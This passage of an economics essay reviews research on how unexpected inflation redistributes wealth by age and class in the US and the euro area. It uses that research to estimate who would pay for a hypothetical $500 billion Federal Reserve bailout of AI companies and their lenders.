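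The renter loses fewer dollars than the saver if wages catch up within three years, but probably has a harder time. The saver still has $200,000, while the renter may have to miss a car payment.

### Old savers and young borrowers in the United States

Doepke and Schneider estimated how such gains and losses would add up across the country. They combined national financial accounts with a Federal Reserve survey of about 4,500 households to work out what each group owned and owed in fixed dollars. They also counted indirect holdings, because a shareholder in a company with a lot of fixed-rate debt gains when inflation makes that debt easier to repay.

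They then asked what would happen if inflation ran 5 percentage points higher than expected for ten years, much as it did in the 1970s. In one version, people are surprised every year and never adjust, so every fixed dollar amount loses 39% of its value. In the other, people learn about the whole episode at the start and protect themselves as soon as each deposit or bond comes due. A payment due in five years loses only about 20%, and a bank deposit loses very little.

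Based on portfolios from 1989, households hurt by inflation lost the equivalent of between 5.7% and 15.2% of GDP. The wealthiest tenth of households bore about two-thirds of the loss. Middle-class households under 45 received about three-quarters of the gains, mainly through their mortgages. The government gained between 5.2% and 13.0% of GDP.

Winners and losers differed more by age than by class. Nearly three-quarters of households aged 35 or under gained, and about 84% of those over 75 lost. Among the over-75s who lost, the average loss was between about 50% and 150% of a year's income.

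| Households over 75 in 1989 | Loss of net worth if always surprised | Loss if warned at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 10.4% | 1.0% |
| Middle class | 15.0% | 2.6% |
| Rich | 10.8% | 4.7% |

The middle class did worst under repeated inflation surprises because it kept so much money in savings accounts. A warning helped the rich less than the middle class because the rich owned more long-term bonds and couldn't reinvest that money for years.

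These results cover only wealth. Doepke and Schneider deliberately left out wages and jobs, so a young worker with a mortgage counts as a winner even if inflation has cut that worker's real pay. They also left open who benefits from the government's gain, which could pay for tax cuts or larger pensions. The portfolio data are also old, so the dollar amounts would be different today.

### The euro area after 2021

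*Who Bears the Costs of Inflation?* (Pallotti, Paz-Pardo and colleagues, 2024) studies the inflation that began in 2021, combining surveys of household spending and wealth in Germany, France, Italy and Spain. It adds up the effects of higher prices, wages and pensions that lagged behind prices, changes in the value of savings and debts, and government help with energy bills.

Prices rose by between 14% and 20% in France, Spain, Germany and Italy over 2021–2023. The average household lost about 3% of three years' income in France and Spain, 7% in Germany and 9% in Italy. German and Italian retirees lost up to 14%. Roughly half of households aged 25 to 44 gained overall, and young French households gained up to 7%. Many young people in France had mortgages, while Italians borrowed less when young and held more deposits and bonds later in life.

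Poor households spent more of their income on food and energy, whose prices rose most. But their overall losses were similar to those of richer households of the same age, largely because rents rose slowly.

An article on an earlier version of the work, which covered only 2021 and 2022, gives a better idea of the typical household. In *The unequal impact of the 2021-22 inflation surge on euro area households* (2024), Pallotti and colleagues estimated that about 70% of households lost and that the median loss was about 4% of two years' income. Middle-income retirees lost 11%, more than poorer retirees, who had less wealth to lose, and richer ones, who owned more property. The median loss would have been larger by 2% of income without energy subsidies and other emergency measures.

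Work on Spain points to the same main causes. *The Heterogeneous Impact of Inflation on Households’ Balance Sheets* (Ferreira, Leiva and colleagues, 2023) separates the effects of fixed-value wealth, slow-moving incomes and different shopping baskets. Differences in shopping baskets mattered about a tenth as much as households' incomes and finances.

The European studies are useful for showing which households are exposed when prices rise faster than expected, but the euro area's losses are a poor forecast of what an American rescue would cost. Europe as a whole became poorer because Russia's invasion of Ukraine made imported energy more expensive. Printing money, by contrast, mostly moves wealth between people, although it can also do wider damage.

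### Did low interest rates protect the young and the poor?

*The Great Redistribution that Wasn't* (Brzoza-Brzezina and Rigato, 2026) models the euro area with households of different ages and wealth. It finds that the shocks behind the inflation hurt the young and the poor most. These households live mainly on wages, which bought less, and have few savings to fall back on. This finding at first seems to contradict Pallotti and colleagues.

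The European Central Bank kept interest rates low until mid-2022, when inflation had passed 8%. In the model, this policy raised demand for workers and reduced the returns that older, richer households earned on their assets. The policy almost cancelled the other shocks' effects on the gap between groups, but also raised inflation.

Pallotti and colleagues measure the effects of the whole episode, including those on fixed-rate debts, while Brzoza-Brzezina and Rigato separate the central bank's contribution from everything else. Brzoza-Brzezina and Rigato conclude that low rates prevented the redistribution, but they cannot draw that conclusion if they measure welfare only by what households consumed at the time.

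The cause of inflation also matters in the United States. In *Are Inflationary Shocks Regressive?*, Del Canto, Grigsby and colleagues (2024) compared an oil shock with a surprise interest-rate cut of 0.25 percentage points. The two raised prices by a similar amount.

| Household | Oil shock | Interest-rate cut |
|---|---|---|
| No high-school diploma | Loses about $800 | Little effect |
| College degree | Gains about $300 | Loses about $2,300 |

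A rate cut hurts college graduates, even though it raises the value of the shares and houses they own, because many are still buying in middle age. Someone who plans to put $20,000 a year into shares gets fewer of them when prices rise. People who are about to sell gain, and those who neither buy nor sell gain nothing they can spend. An oil shock lowers share prices, so it benefits the people who are still buying.

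Inflation caused by a large Federal Reserve rescue would resemble the rate cut more than the oil shock. A rescue that stopped shares from falling would help older owners who were about to sell and hurt younger people who had hoped to buy cheaply.

### Jobs and wealth when a central bank buys bonds

Central banks buy bonds mainly to lower long-term interest rates and so encourage spending and hiring. Much of the evidence on jobs comes from monetary easing in general, including ordinary rate cuts. Brzoza-Brzezina and Rigato cite research by Dossche and colleagues, who found that easing reduces inequality mainly because it lowers unemployment among the poorest households. Del Canto and colleagues cite German tax and employment records, which show that low earners' pay responded most. They also cite US research by Bartscher and colleagues, who found larger job gains for Black households than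 for white ones.

In Danish records, looser monetary policy raised income, consumption and wealth more for people who already had high incomes, partly because of the returns on their investments.

*Monetary Policy and Wealth Inequalities in Great Britain* (2019) used household data from 2006 to 2016 and found that quantitative easing widened the wealth gap. Lower interest rates also moved wealth from savers to borrowers, so not all the effects favoured the rich.

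Easing can narrow the gap in income while widening the gap in wealth. Suppose bond purchases lead to a $40,000-a-year job for one in every 200 poor households and raise asset prices by 5%. Poor households gain an average of $200 a year, while a family with $2 million in shares and property gains $100,000 on paper. A critic who counts only wealth would miss the benefit to the people who found work.

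How many jobs an AI rescue would save depends on what the money finances. A general rate cut would support hiring across the economy, but buying bad loans from a private credit fund may save few jobs if the data centres those loans financed would have kept running anyway.

### Low inflation after 2008, high inflation after 2020

The Federal Reserve bought trillions of dollars of bonds in both periods. After 2008, US inflation stayed close to or below 2% for most of a decade, but in 2022 it reached about 9%.

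The first episode is strong evidence against the claim that bond purchases always cause high inflation. The CFA Institute Research Foundation's *Puzzles of Inflation, Money, and Debt* notes that central banks flooded banks with reserves for almost ten years while inflation stayed low and stable. Before the pandemic, central banks in other rich countries also bought government bonds on a large scale and still struggled to raise inflation to their targets, according to Liberty Street Economics (2021).

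One explanation for the difference is that much more of the new money reached the public after 2020. M2 grew by 7% in the year after the 2008 crisis and by 24% in the year after the pandemic began, according to an opinion piece in The Hub, a Canadian news site. Its author had wrongly predicted inflation in 2009, and attributes the mistake to the public's rush into safe bank deposits, because people wanted to hold the extra money rather than spend it.

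Others put more weight on government spending. The economist Robert Barro (2022) points out that the Federal Reserve was similarly aggressive after 2008 and from 2020, so its policy alone can't explain why only the second episode brought high inflation. From March 2020 to March 2022, the Fed kept short-term rates at zero and expanded its assets from $4 trillion to about $9 trillion. But Congress also sent far more money directly to households and businesses than it had after 2008.

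The St. Louis Fed's *The Fiscal Origin of the COVID-19 Price Surge* describes the theory behind this view. Monetarists relate prices to the money supply, usually a broad measure such as M2, while the fiscal theory of the price level relates them to everything the government owes, including its bonds. If the government owes $100 and people expect future budget surpluses worth $100, the debt holds its value. If the government then hands out another $10 of bonds and nobody expects it ever to raise taxes or cut spending to cover them, people try to spend the extra wealth. Prices rise by 10%, which brings the real value of the debt back in line with the expected surpluses.

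A third explanation is that the pandemic and the war in Ukraine made goods scarce, as factories and ports closed and energy prices rose. The US economy also had little spare capacity to meet extra spending, unlike after the 2008 crisis. Unemployment was still above 9% two years after that crisis, but it was below 4% by the spring of 2022.

These explanations overlap, because the Federal Reserve bought much of the debt that financed the payments to households, and those payments added to the demand for scarce goods. In Brzoza-Brzezina and Rigato's model, the main causes of inflation in the euro area were loose monetary policy and a rise in the prices companies charged relative to their costs. Economists still disagree about how much each cause contributed.

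An AI rescue of $500 billion would be small by comparison. To match the 24% growth in M2, the Federal Reserve would have to create about $5.6 trillion. The money would also go to different recipients. Households that receive cheques in an emergency spend much of the money within months. If they spent 40% in the first year, $500 billion in cheques might add $200 billion to spending. If the government protected bond funds and insurers instead, most of the benefit would be savings that people didn't lose. At Baker's figure of 3 cents of extra spending a year for each dollar of wealth, $500 billion would add only $15 billion a year.

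A rescue aimed at lenders is therefore less likely to cause high inflation than many bailout critics expect, particularly during a slump. It may also be less fair, because the money would go to people who already have savings. The inflation risk would rise if Congress added large payments to households and investment projects.

### Does everyone pay a little?

The studies of household finances don't support the idea that inflation causes a small, even loss for everyone who uses the currency. People who make the popular argument about AI bailouts assume this when they say nobody has much reason to object. Most people in a survey that Pallotti and colleagues cite thought inflation was more likely to hurt those with low incomes.

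If a $500 billion rescue raised prices by 2.1%, the saver with $200,000 would lose about $4,200, nearly three times the average cost per resident. The homeowner would gain about $6,200 over the life of the mortgage. The renter would lose about $1,000 if wages took a year to catch up, which is more than the $700 a worker with the same pay would owe under the income-tax increase.

Older people would pay more than their share, but most have some protection. According to the Center for Retirement Research's *How Does Inflation Impact Near Retirees and Retirees?*, Social Security pensions rise with prices, and shares should hold up better than bonds as long as the Federal Reserve doesn't cause a recession while fighting inflation. A retiree who lives on Social Security and owns a home is fairly safe, but inflation would erode the value of a fixed private pension and a large savings account.

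Wealthy people can lose from inflation and gain from the rescue. A rich investor might lose $20,000 on $1 million of government bonds but recover far more if the rescue also covered a private credit fund they had invested in. Owners of property and shares have some protection because rents and company revenues tend to rise with prices. People with student loans or other fixed-rate debts gain in the same way as homeowners with mortgages, though usually by less.

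Foreigners would bear some of the cost. Doepke and Schneider found that by 2004 foreigners held more fixed-value US assets than American households, and that ten years of higher inflation would have cost them between 6.9% and 12.0% of US GDP. Foreign investors now hold more than $9 trillion of US government debt. An unexpected 2.1% price rise would cost them about $190 billion on that debt alone, provided the dollar lost as much value abroad as at home. Foreign investors can't vote against the rescue, but those who had lent to the AI companies would also receive part of it.

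Foreign investors can also charge more the next time they lend. If they expected more surprises of this kind and asked for an extra 0.1 percentage points of interest on $9 trillion, the US government would eventually pay them another $9 billion a year.
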